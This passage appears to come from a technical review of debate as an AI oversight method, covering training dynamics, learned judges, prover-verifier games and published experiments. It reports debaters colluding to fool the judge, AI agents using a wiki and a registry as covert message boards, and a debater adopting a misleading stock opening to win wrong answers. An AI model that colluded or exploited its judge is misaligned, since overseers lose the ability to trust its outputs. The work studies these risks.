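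The total now has a minus sign, so the debaters compete more than the developer intended. The verdict keeps its full weight, but each debater's own bonus counts for half. In the polite-or-rebut game with $g=0.6$, this changes the equilibrium from politeness to rebuttal. With eight debates in the group, a debater's own bonus keeps 15/16 of its weight, so the change is small.

### Separate baselines for each role

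With large groups, a pooled baseline barely changes the average update, but it makes each update noisier. Suppose the critic wins 90 per cent of debates and the baseline is 0.5. The proposer's average advantage is then −0.4, so most updates make whatever the proposer said less likely and whatever the critic said more likely. These effects cancel over enough debates, but a training batch is too small for them to cancel fully. In a shared network, the noise from one role also disturbs the other.

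Feng and colleagues show that this can make updates dangerously large. If an agent's rewards have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the pooled rewards have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared size of the agent's updates grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

In a constant-sum debate that contributes one reward from each role, this factor is exactly 1 for both debaters, however uneven the results. Uneven results therefore don't make the updates too large, but they do waste much of each one. If the critic wins 90 per cent of debates, 64 per cent of the average squared advantage comes from the gap between the roles' means, which carries no information about what either debater did well. The factor can exceed 1 if one role contributes more samples. For example, the critic's factor is about 1.6 if the proposer speaks twice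 and the critic once, each turn counts separately, and the proposer wins 90 per cent of debates.

Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping a separate baseline for each role in each game, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After each game, they update the running average $b_p$ of the rewards in role $p$ and subtract it from the reward:

$$b_p\leftarrow 0.95\,b_p+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A_p=R_p-b_p .$$

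If the proposer usually loses, a loss now produces a small negative advantage and a rare win produces a large positive one. The method does not change the players' incentives because it only adjusts the baseline subtracted from each reward.

In experiments on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, removing the role baselines shrank the model's written reasoning from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent. The comparison algorithm used no baseline at all, but subtracting a baseline pooled across both roles would have changed nothing, because the mean reward across both roles in a zero-sum game is always 0.

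Yuan and colleagues found less uniform results. They trained a model on Kuhn poker and tested it on Leduc poker, a larger game. With role-separated advantages, its normalised scores were 64 when moving first and 62 when moving second. Without them, the scores were 36 and 22. But a model trained on tic-tac-toe played that game better when moving first without the separation. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where both players receive the same reward, removing the separation lowered the score only from 55.6 to 52.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that separating the roles is critical only when their rewards are distributed differently. The rewards are likely to differ in this way in a debate between a proposer and a critic, since the critic sees the proposal before it speaks.

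Feng and colleagues also found that separate baselines improved results with and without weight sharing, but their agents all had a common reward.

### Collusion between copies

Even with the right updates, the two debaters might collude because they are the same model. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes colluding debaters as effectively forming one collective agent with a goal other than truthful argument. Debate's safety guarantees could then break down. The paper's formal framework can rule out collective agency under certain conditions.

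The motive to collude would come from goals that extend beyond the debate. Suppose a model has the goal of making its developers believe a particular false claim, whether its prompt tells it to propose or to criticise. The two roles' rewards add up to 1 in every debate, so if the model weights them equally, its total reward doesn't change when one role deliberately lets the other win. A constant-sum reward gives the two roles opposing interests only to the extent that the model in each role aims for that role's reward.

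Copies of a model may also find it easier to coordinate. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More than Independent*, after two incidents in which AI agents used an internal software registry and a public wiki as message boards, against their developers' intentions. In their experiment, copies of a model take the same quiz, and each has some of the answers. They can all write to a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find another's answers only by guessing the exact page title. The prompt forbids sharing answers and does not mention that the other participants are copies.

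On average across five models, copies of the same model found and used a forbidden answer in 17 per cent of their opportunities when two were playing and in 56 per cent when 128 were playing. The figure for pairs is more relevant to debate. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups, because the two models tended to choose different titles.

Collusion also varied widely between models, and more capable ones did not necessarily collude more. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 per cent of opportunities without the rule and never with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded even without the rule.

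Players in this game lose nothing by helping another copy, but a debater who holds back a rebuttal gives up reward. Debaters can read each other's statements, so they don't need to guess what the other will choose. The judge reads those statements too, so coordinating in secret would require a hidden signal. Tan and colleagues cite research in which two copies of a model gave the same answer far more often than two people did, but the copies agreed less often when they had to agree on something harder, such as one exact scheme for hiding messages.

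Using copies also has an advantage. Kovařík points out that copies are similar in skill as well as beliefs, so neither side should win merely by being the stronger model, although the rules may still favour one role.

The main reply to the collusion argument is that if the debater who was supposed to lose ever gives its best rebuttal and wins, an own-reward update makes that rebuttal more likely, whatever the model would prefer overall. In a blog post on their experiments, Kenton and colleagues accept that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They argue that debate training is different because it starts with models that do not collude and trains them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". They therefore recommend training models through debate before relying on debates to catch bad behaviour in use.

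The argument is strongest when the rewards are constant-sum. In the earlier game, both debaters receive a bonus of 0.2 if neither attacks. If the shared network holds back with probability $q$ in either role, holding back earns a debater $0.2q-0.1$ more than attacking. Own-reward training therefore leads the network to attack every time if it starts out holding back less than half the time, and to hold back every time if it starts above half. Without the bonus, attacking is always better, so training leads the network to attack every time, provided it sometimes attacks at the start.

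That last condition matters because training can't reinforce the damaging rebuttal if the model never gives it in either role. In a 2026 experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a shared network on zero-sum debates with separate role baselines, and prompted the debaters to give wrong answers and collude on health questions. Performance on those questions improved more slowly than on others, as it would if the debaters were protecting each other's wrong answers. But the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on other topics, so Brown and colleagues ruled out collusion as the cause. They think improvement was slow mainly because what the model learned on other topics didn't carry over to health questions. A model told to collude may do it less skilfully than one pursuing its own goals, so the result is only weak evidence about the second, more worrying case.

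A developer worried about collusion could use two different models. The mixed-group results of Tan and colleagues suggest that these would coordinate less well. Two separately trained copies of the same starting model would probably help less, since both would inherit its habits and any goals it already had. But using different models gives up the shared beliefs and equal skill that Kovařík values, and a debate between unequal models may reward the stronger debater more than the truer answer.

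## A judge that learns while the debaters learn

Suppose a developer updates the judge after every batch of debates, using questions with known answers. The current judge still gives A a reward of $r$ and B a reward of $1-r$, so the debaters remain in a constant-sum game. Over 1,000 debates, their rewards add up to 1,000 whatever the judge learns. The debaters therefore can't both gain by influencing what the judge learns, although one may gain at the other's expense. For instance, a critic would benefit if the judge came to distrust proposers.

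But the judge is now a third player with its own loss to reduce, and the debaters' game changes from one step to the next. The classical convergence results assume the players face the same game in every round.

### Why the averages stop working

Let $r_t(x,y)$ be A's chance of winning under the judge of round $t$. The debaters' average regrets now add up to

$$\rho_A+\rho_B=\max_x \frac1T\sum_t r_t(x,y_t)-\min_y \frac1T\sum_t r_t(x_t,y).$$

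With a frozen judge, the first average equals $r(x,\bar y)$, so B's average strategy $\bar y$ is all A needs to know about B. If the judge changes, this average also depends on which version of the judge was in use when B played each strategy, and that can't be determined from $\bar y$.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match. Suppose instead that A wins on a match in odd rounds and on a mismatch in even rounds. Under both rules, the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time. Averaged over the two rules, every pair of choices gives A a 50 per cent chance of winning.

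If A always shows heads while B shows heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, A wins every round. Averaging both the game and B's play over the rounds would lead us to expect A to win only 50 per cent of the time.

Suppose both players always show heads. A wins the odd rounds and B the even ones. Neither has any regret, because no fixed choice would have won either player more than half the rounds. Yet the loser of each round could have won it for certain by showing tails. Under either rule, the players' average strategies are as far from equilibrium as possible, even though the equilibrium never changed. You could not detect the problem from the win rate, because it is 50 per cent in equilibrium too.

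More realistic learners can fail in the same way. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs vary in a repeating cycle while the equilibrium stays fixed. It proves that the average strategies of standard no-regret learners can miss this equilibrium, even in a version of matching pennies where only the size of the stakes varies. In another example, each player chooses a number by following the gradient of their own payoff, and the payoffs change sign on an uneven schedule. The equilibrium is 0 for both players, but their averages settle at about −0.21 and 0.21.

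Fiez and colleagues prove that the average payoffs do converge in two-player games with a fixed equilibrium that uses every option, and that they converge to the average value of the games in the cycle. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) studies the harder case of a moving equilibrium, and finds that learning can diverge from it when the game's cycle synchronises with the players' learning cycle.

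Regret also becomes a poorer guide to what a debater should have done, because it compares strategies against the sequence of judges that the run actually produced. Suppose a misleading statistic would have won 70 per cent of debates against every judge in a run, but only because no debater used it, so no judge learned to discount it. Measured by regret, a debater that won half its debates would have done better with the statistic. But if it had used the statistic from the start, the judge might have learned to discount it within a few hundred debates.

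### When the judge settles down

If the judge changes little, the old argument still gives a useful bound. Let $r$ be A's chance of winning under the final judge, let $\delta_t$ be the largest difference between $r_t$ and $r$ for any pair of strategies, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of $\delta_t$ over the run. Replacing every earlier judge with the final one changes each average in the regret formula by at most $\bar\delta$, so

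$$\max_x r(x,\bar y)-\min_y r(\bar x,y)\;\le\;\rho_A+\rho_B+2\bar\delta .$$

Suppose the judge differs from its final version by up to 0.5 in the first tenth of training and by up to 0.01 after that. Then $\bar\delta$ is at most 0.059, and the judge's learning adds at most 12 percentage points to the gap. If the developer drops the first tenth and measures both regret and average play over the rest, the judge's learning adds at most 2 points. In the flipping pennies game, $\bar\delta$ is 0.5 and the bound is 1, which equals the gap when both players always show heads.

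A developer can estimate $\delta_t$ by scoring old debates with the final judge. The estimate may be too low, because the bound also covers strategies that neither debater tried.

*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (2022) bounds a quantity closer to what developers deploy. This quantity is the gap between each round's strategies and equilibrium in that round's game, summed over the run. The bound grows with how much the payoffs change between rounds. If the changes die away quickly enough, the average gap shrinks to zero. If they stay the same size, the bound grows as fast as the number of rounds and no longer guarantees that the average gap shrinks.

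### The judge as a third player

The debaters' rewards add up to 1, so the three players' payoffs add up to 1 minus the judge's loss, which varies. Adjusting the judge's payoff so that the total is always zero would not necessarily recover the guarantees.

This would not help, because a three-player zero-sum game can contain any two-player general-sum game. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) point out in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that it is enough to add a dummy player whose payoff is minus the total of the other two. In the earlier game of two friends choosing a restaurant, the dummy would lose 3 when the friends met and nothing when they ate apart. The dummy makes no choices, so the friends face the same decisions as before and can still end up eating alone. Any guarantee that held for every three-player zero-sum game would therefore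 also hold for every two-player general-sum game.

Cai, Candogan and colleagues identify an exception in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. If all players' payoffs sum to zero, the average strategies of no-regret learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, as they do with two players. But unlike in two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. For example, when three players play matching pennies in pairs, all showing heads can be an equilibrium and so can all showing tails, but some showing heads while others show tails is not.

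Debate does not have this pairwise structure. How well an argument works on a particular version of the judge depends on the opponent's reply, so A's payoff does not split into one part that depends on B and another that depends on the judge.

In *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020) use polymatrix games to study payoffs that change in response to the players. In one example, a population plays a form of rock-paper-scissors in an environment that makes each option less rewarding as it becomes more common. Similarly, a debate judge might become harder to persuade with an argument it has seen many times. Skoulakis and colleagues treat the environment as another player, which turns the changing game into a fixed one.

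They prove that average strategies then converge to equilibrium under several conditions. The new game must be polymatrix, and its payoffs must sum to zero once each player's payoffs are multiplied by some positive number. It must have a unique equilibrium, in which every player uses all of its options. All the players, including the environment, must follow replicator dynamics, in which an option's share grows in proportion to how far it outperforms the player's average. Even then, the strategies themselves keep returning close to where they started, so the latest checkpoint could be far from equilibrium.

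A debate can meet the condition on the sum. If A always defends the true answer and the judge's payoff is the probability it gives to A, then counting B's payoff twice makes the total constant:

$$r+2(1-r)+r=2 .$$

Subtracting a constant from one player's payoff brings the total to zero. This fails if A is a proposer whose answers are sometimes wrong, because the judge's payoff then rises with $r$ in some debates and falls with $r$ in others. In both cases, the theorem does not cover a judge that weighs each argument against the reply to it.

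### Who commits first

The honest debater and an accuracy-seeking judge share an interest, but they may fail to act on it. Suppose the judge ignores the transcript and always gives each side 50 per cent. The debaters then have no reason to write anything useful. If they write noise, the judge has no reason to start reading, so nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in a simpler game. A prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question and tries to make a weaker verifier answer "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The verifier tries to answer correctly. The goal is a protocol that is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can do so when the answer is "no". Whether training is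 likely to find such a protocol depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Nothing, in theory |
| Neither | No, but a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover | No | The prover sends messages that reveal nothing |

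A verifier that commits first can choose to accept only valid proofs, and the prover's best response is to supply them whenever they exist. The table assumes the verifier commits before it sees the questions. If it sees a question first, it can adopt the rule "answer yes" or "answer no" for that question and learn nothing about checking proofs. A debate judge that trains repeatedly on the same labelled questions could similarly memorise the answers.

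When the prover commits first, its logarithmic reward causes the problem. If half the answers are "yes", the prover, like a debater rewarded in log-probability, scores better on average when the verifier stays at 50 per cent than when the verifier is nearly certain either way. This gives the prover an incentive to send noise.

With a second debater, someone loses reward when the transcript is noisy. If the rewards are $r$ and $1-r$, an honest debater who could have won 99 per cent of the time averages only 0.5 when the judge cannot follow the debate. That debater therefore has a reason to make the transcript clear, provided that the judge's verdict already depends somewhat on the transcript.

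A frozen judge commits first in a sense, but nobody chose its weights by checking how debaters would respond to them. To make the judge a true leader, the developer would have to compare judges by their accuracy after the debaters had adapted to each one. That takes a lot of compute, so Anil and colleagues alternated ordinary updates to the verifier and the prover, with five verifier updates for each prover update in their smaller task. They then froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by continuing to train the prover and then by optimising the messages directly.

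In the smaller task, the prover saw a single bit and could send either a message that proved its value or one of several that revealed nothing. In the larger task, it directed the verifier to part of a 10×10 image containing a coloured plus sign. Precision, the share of accepted cases that deserved acceptance, was at least 0.99 in every test. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0. Anil and colleagues warn against judging success by accuracy during training, because the verifier may have learned to spot a "tell", a habit of the prover that happens to reveal the answer.

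*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) also makes the verifier the leader, but requires it to withstand only provers from the same model family. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes the answer from a fixed solver and has the prover present it in a form the verifier can check, so training the verifier cannot change which answers the system gives.

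### An experiment with debaters that never need to learn

When two debaters and a judge are all learning, it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure. A 2026 experiment avoided this problem by replacing the debaters with a search program. The experiment builds on an earlier one by Irving and colleagues that used small images. Each image has 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, sees only four of them. One side, A, names one of ten classes, such as a digit, and then both sides choose which cells to reveal. In the basic version, the other side, B, names no class and only tries to lower the judge's score for A's class.

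The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent names a class and picks all four cells to support it. The main measure was how often A or the consultant named the correct class. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), and from a "whitened" version of each, made so that simple linear patterns no longer distinguish the classes.

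They first trained a judge on randomly chosen cells and froze it, then calculated optimal play by checking every possible sequence of cells. In the table, "average over all choices" means choosing the class with the highest average rating from the judge across all 58,905 sets of four cells, with nobody selecting evidence.

| Images | Average over all choices | Consultancy | Debate, two cells each in turn |
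|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy on every set of images, by up to 22.7 points, but it beat simple averaging on only three of the six, and by less than 2 points. The experimenters also weakened the agents by making them choose at random among their best few options. As the consultant grew stronger, accuracy under consultancy fell by between 3 and 23 points, because the consultant got better at finding rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. Debate stayed close to the average at every strength and never beat it by more than 2.9 points. The experimenters conclude that B mainly kept A away from those rare sets. They found little sign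 that the exchange helped the judge solve harder problems, the benefit that the complexity argument for debate predicts.

They then trained judges to predict the true class from the cells the agents chose. These judges could also see the class A had named.

| Protocol, with a trained judge | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells each in turn | 93.4% | 75.4% |
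| Debate, alternating single cells | 88.9% | 65.5% |

With trained judges, debate's advantage disappeared. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy was 25 points more accurate than with the frozen judge, while two-turn debate was only 2 points more accurate. This is what one would expect if B had mainly protected a judge with fixed weaknesses. The comparison is not exact, since the trained judges had a different design and faced a weaker search, which checked only 1,296 plays per image, about 2 per cent of the possible sets of cells in consultancy. The experimenters could not explain why alternating single cells did worse.

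The trained judges mostly learned to accept the class that A named, but they still lowered their scores often enough when A lied to keep A mostly honest. They made little use of the debate. A judge trained without information about which side had revealed which cells reached 94.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 93.3 per cent for a judge given this information. The information made more difference for judges that could not see A's class, whose accuracy was 92.3 per cent with it and 87.0 per cent without.

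Another version shows that a zero-sum payoff doesn't guarantee useful evidence. B also named a class before any cells were revealed, and A's payoff was the judge's score for A's class minus its score for B's. When A's class was strong, B did best by naming the same one. The payoff was then zero whatever cells they revealed, so every choice of cells was optimal and the judge learned almost nothing from them. On MNIST, judges that could not see the named classes identified only 58 per cent of images correctly, slightly fewer than with random cells, although A's class was right 94 per cent of the time. The experimenters recommend that B name its class only after the last cell is revealed, so that both sides have a reason to reveal useful evidence.

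The results may not carry over to harder questions. Random cells of these images usually point to the right class, whereas random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about it. The judges also saw no written arguments. In a follow-up, the agents could attach a one-bit signal to each cell, but they mostly used it to repeat A's class, and accuracy barely changed.

### Why the training loop follows a single function

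The experimenters argue that their training loop avoids the cycles that arise when several players learn at once. Let $w$ be the judge's weights and $z_w$ the play that the program finds best against that judge. The judge's average loss is

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w,z_w)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how poorly the judge predicts the true class from that play. The weights appear twice, because they affect both the judge's prediction and the play it sees. Each training step takes the gradient of the prediction and holds the play fixed. This would normally omit part of the slope. But the program chooses from a finite list of plays, and a tiny change in $w$ almost never changes which one is best. The step therefore follows the true gradient of $L$ almost everywhere. The judge is in effect the leader in the sense of Anil and colleagues, since $L$ already includes the agents' best response.

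The argument does not rule out every cycle. The judge's loss can jump at the exact points where the best play switches. An update that corrects one mistake may make a different play optimal, and the next update may then reverse the correction. The judge's weights would barely move while the agents alternated between two plays. The experimenters saw no instability in practice. Debaters with their own weights would not have even this limited protection against cycles, because they adapt gradually and the judge would train against opponents that had not yet found their best response.

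### A falling loss and answers no better than chance

The experimenters abandoned one design after it failed. In that design, the judge gave a single probability that A's claim was correct, instead of predicting the class of the image. A tried to raise this number and B tried to lower it, so the debaters' game remained constant-sum. The judge's loss fell steadily, but in ten of thirteen runs A named the right class between 9.8 and 10.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The best of the other three runs reached 20.4 per cent.

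The experimenters' explanation is that a judge should train on exactly what the protocol is meant to produce, in this case the right class. They do not say how the mismatch led to the collapse, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference. When nearly all claims are false, a judge that only has to grade them can do well just by learning that A is usually wrong. If A is right 10 per cent of the time, a judge that always assigns a probability of 10 per cent has an average loss of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for a judge that always assigns 50 per cent.

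That loss does not favour true claims over false ones. If A were right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that always gave a 90 per cent probability that A was right would also have a loss of 0.33. Training might have to pass through a period when A was right about half the time and its claims were harder to grade to get from one state to the other. By contrast, a judge that must name the class has a loss of 2.30 if it can do no better than chance, so more informative evidence can always lower its loss.

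The same risk could affect debates where the judge decides whether a proposed solution is correct. A developer could watch for it by tracking the proposer's accuracy separately from the judge's loss, or reduce it by including a fixed share of correct solutions in the judge's training data. The judge can give a probability for every possible answer when there are ten classes, but not when questions are open-ended. The experimenters haven't solved this problem, but they suggest asking the judge how likely each debater's answer is to be right and using reinforcement learning to train the judge's own final answer.

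### Whether to train the judge

The main argument for training the judge is that debaters will find and exploit any fixed error in the judge. The image experiment shows how damaging this can be even when the judge performs well on ordinary evidence. Training the judge also tests the theory more fairly, because the theory assumes that only computing power limits the judge. If debate helps only when the judge is frozen, the benefit may come from protecting a poor judge, and a better judge might not need that protection.

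Freezing the judge makes it possible to measure a debater's progress. If the debater's win rate against a fixed opponent rises from 50 to 60 per cent, it has become more persuasive to that judge. If the judge is still learning, the same rise could mean that the judge has become easier to persuade. Freezing the judge also restores the fixed game that the convergence results require.

Training the judge on accuracy also requires questions with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions where nobody knows the answer. The judge might learn to recognise weak arguments in general, or it might come to rely on habits that the current debaters lose as they improve. If a person makes the final decision, a developer can train that person only to a limited extent. The experimenters acknowledge that their trained judges do not represent this situation.

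A developer can combine the two approaches by training the judge first and then freezing it while the debaters continue to learn. The classical results then apply to the rounds after the freeze, as far as they apply to language models at all. If accuracy on held-out questions falls during those rounds, the debaters have probably found weaknesses in the judge that its training didn't correct. The developer can add the new debates to the judge's training data and repeat the process. Keeping the old debates in the data also matters, because a small judge may correct one weakness by reopening another, and the debaters could then alternate between exploiting the two.

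## Published runs that train the judge

In 2023 Anthropic trained a judge alongside its debaters, using one network for both debaters and adding a bonus to the verdict. Radhakrishnan (2023) says in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that the aim was to find out whether models as capable as Claude 2 were good enough for debate research.

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the passage. Each defended one of two possible answers in a single statement. Software marked the debaters' quotations that matched the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so in this run neither debater saw the other's statement, and each had to guess what objections to answer.

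### The training loop, line by line

Radhakrishnan gives the procedure as pseudocode, which runs as follows for each debate.

1. The program decides at random whether the judge will learn from this debate.
2. It draws a question from the training set.
3. It sets debater A and debater B equal to the same network. Only their prompts differ.
4. The network writes A's argument from A's prompt and B's argument from B's prompt.
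5. A preference model scores each argument, given that debater's prompt.
6. The program puts both arguments into the judge's prompt and reads the judge's logits for the tokens "A" and "B". A logit is the raw score that a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.
7. Each argument becomes a training episode, with its own reward, for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
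8. If the judge is learning from this debate, it trains to output the correct answer when shown the same question and arguments. A second, "blind" judge trains on the question and the two answers alone.

Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the preference-model scores and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the judge's logits. The rewards are

$$u_A=m_A+\ell_A-\ell_B,\qquad u_B=m_B+\ell_B-\ell_A .$$

The difference between the logits is the log-odds of the judge's verdict, so the verdict terms cancel and the total is $m_A+m_B$. That total varies from debate to debate, so the game is general-sum as written.

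However, the bonus is separable. A wrote its argument without seeing B's, so changing B's policy cannot change $m_A$. For any fixed version of the judge, the game therefore has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

A separable bonus can still change what the debaters write. Suppose a blunt argument scores 0.5 lower with the preference model than a polite one. The debater should make the blunt argument only if it adds more than 0.5 to the log-odds. That means moving a judge from 50 per cent to above 62 per cent, or from 90 per cent to above 94 per cent. Radhakrishnan reports that later experiments without the preference-model score gave qualitatively similar results. Without that score, the rewards sum to exactly zero.

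The pseudocode shows PPO with no KL term, but it is only an outline. PPO software for language models often includes a KL penalty, so the actual run may have had one. If so, that penalty would have been separable too.

Sharing weights did not give the debaters a shared interest either, because each argument earned its own side's reward rather than the total. That leaves the changing judge and possible interference between the two roles inside the network.

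### Better judging without a clear gain from better debating

All the models started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. They trained on 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan tested them on another 500.

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge trained on the same questions and got no better at new ones. The judge's improvement therefore came from reading the arguments better, not from learning which kinds of answer tend to be right. With 500 test questions, the first rise of 1.6 points could be chance, but the full rise of 4.6 points is less likely to be.

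Each version of the judge assessed arguments from the same collection of debaters, some weak and some strong, so the table measures only what the judge learned. To test whether better arguments helped, Radhakrishnan gave each debater an Elo rating, which chess uses to rank players by their wins and losses. Ratings rose with training, and rose further when the debater wrote several arguments and submitted the one that most persuaded the judge. But when two equally strong debaters met, the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to their rating.

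The debaters became more persuasive without making the truth noticeably easier to find. Radhakrishnan thinks the models' limited ability is the more likely explanation and does not count the result heavily against debate. That may be right, but the gain in the table still supports training judges and provides little evidence about training debaters. Mismatched debaters were a bigger problem, because accuracy depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest side had the higher rating. The judge from step 50 handled mismatches better than earlier versions.

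The clearest benefit of a learned judge appears in Radhakrishnan's reply to a reader's comment. In early experiments with a frozen judge, the debater found a stock opening for defending wrong answers. It granted that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured the wrong one. This persuaded the judge, but it stopped being a problem once the judge was trained in parallel with the debater.

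This is probably because the debater used the opening phrase when it was defending a wrong answer. A judge that trains on correct answers then learns to reject the side that uses the phrase, so the debater has to drop it. Until then, the phrase is a "tell" of the kind Anil and colleagues warn about, and it can make the judge look better than it is.

Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test as the next step. The developer would train a debater and a judge on many tasks with known answers, freeze the judge, and then train a fresh debater on a task the judge had never seen. If the judge's accuracy rose as the new debater improved, debate would be helping where the judge had no answers to learn from.

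### Prover–estimator debate and its rewards

Another line of work trains a model to put probabilities on the claims in a debate. The motivation is a weakness in debates where one debater, A, splits its case into subclaims and the other, B, picks one to attack. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so both know that one of A's subclaims is false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which is not feasible, so B has to guess which subclaim to attack and A usually wins.

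*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replaces the attacker with an estimator, which only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten intervals contains a factor, nobody knows which, and each subclaim says that one of the intervals contains no factor. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, so it gains little.

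The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. In round $k$ the prover receives

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(z_k-\hat p_k)$$

and the estimator receives $-r_k$. Here $\hat p_k$ is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim in the round before. The prover sets $a_k$ to 1 if it considers that estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Except in the last round, $z_k$ is the answer, 0 or 1, that follows from the subclaims when their truth values are drawn at random from the estimator's new probabilities. An estimator that contradicts itself between rounds therefore loses reward. In the last round, $z_0$ is the human judge's own answer.

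The number $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho$ per cent chance of being wrong. The first version of the proof, in 2025, defined this condition incorrectly. A July 2026 revision corrected it by bounding the error in each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

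The prover also gains a small opening reward, and the estimator loses the same amount, if the prover's answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The payoffs therefore sum to zero in every debate. The human judge answers one narrow question at the end and does not learn, so the estimator is a debater in this protocol.

### What Guan and Hou changed

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of this protocol in *When Debate Fails*, again with questions from QuALITY. The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final claims were true.

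The estimator did not train on the negative of the prover's reward. It trained at every iteration to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability $p$ and the truth value $y$ that the commercial models assigned. Its reward for each subclaim was

$$-(y-p)^2 .$$

The prover trained every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty toward the starting model. Guan and Hou give no formula for the prover's reward, but they say it favours subclaims on which the estimator is badly calibrated and decompositions that lead to correct final answers.

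The table shows how the change affects the estimator. Suppose that in the last round the estimator has given a false subclaim an 80 per cent chance of being true.

| Prover's verdict on the estimate | Prover, original rules | Estimator, original rules | Estimator, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| Too low | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

Under the original rules, the estimator gains when the prover misjudges the error, but with the Brier score the estimator loses 0.64 whatever the prover does. If the prover kept its original reward, the game would fail the separability test at any scale, because no multiple of the estimator's score could offset a payoff that depends on both the prover's verdict and the estimate together.

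Guan and Hou's prover may instead have earned exactly the estimator's squared error, in which case those two terms would cancel. The reward for correct final answers would remain, because the estimator's loss has no matching term. That reward is probably not separable either, because the prover reads the estimator's probabilities before choosing which subclaim to pursue. So the rewards are not constant-sum on either reading.

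The change turns the estimator from an opponent into something close to a learned judge. It is trained on labels to be accurate, and its probabilities help set the prover's reward. Guan and Hou justify the change by arguing that a well-calibrated estimator protects the protocol from a dishonest prover. The choice is sensible when labels are available, but the zero-sum theorem does not cover it. A loss that weights all subclaims equally also does not specifically train the estimator to be accurate on the ones the prover will choose.

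### Why the run failed

Training achieved very little. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so the KL penalty can hardly have affected the game. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent.

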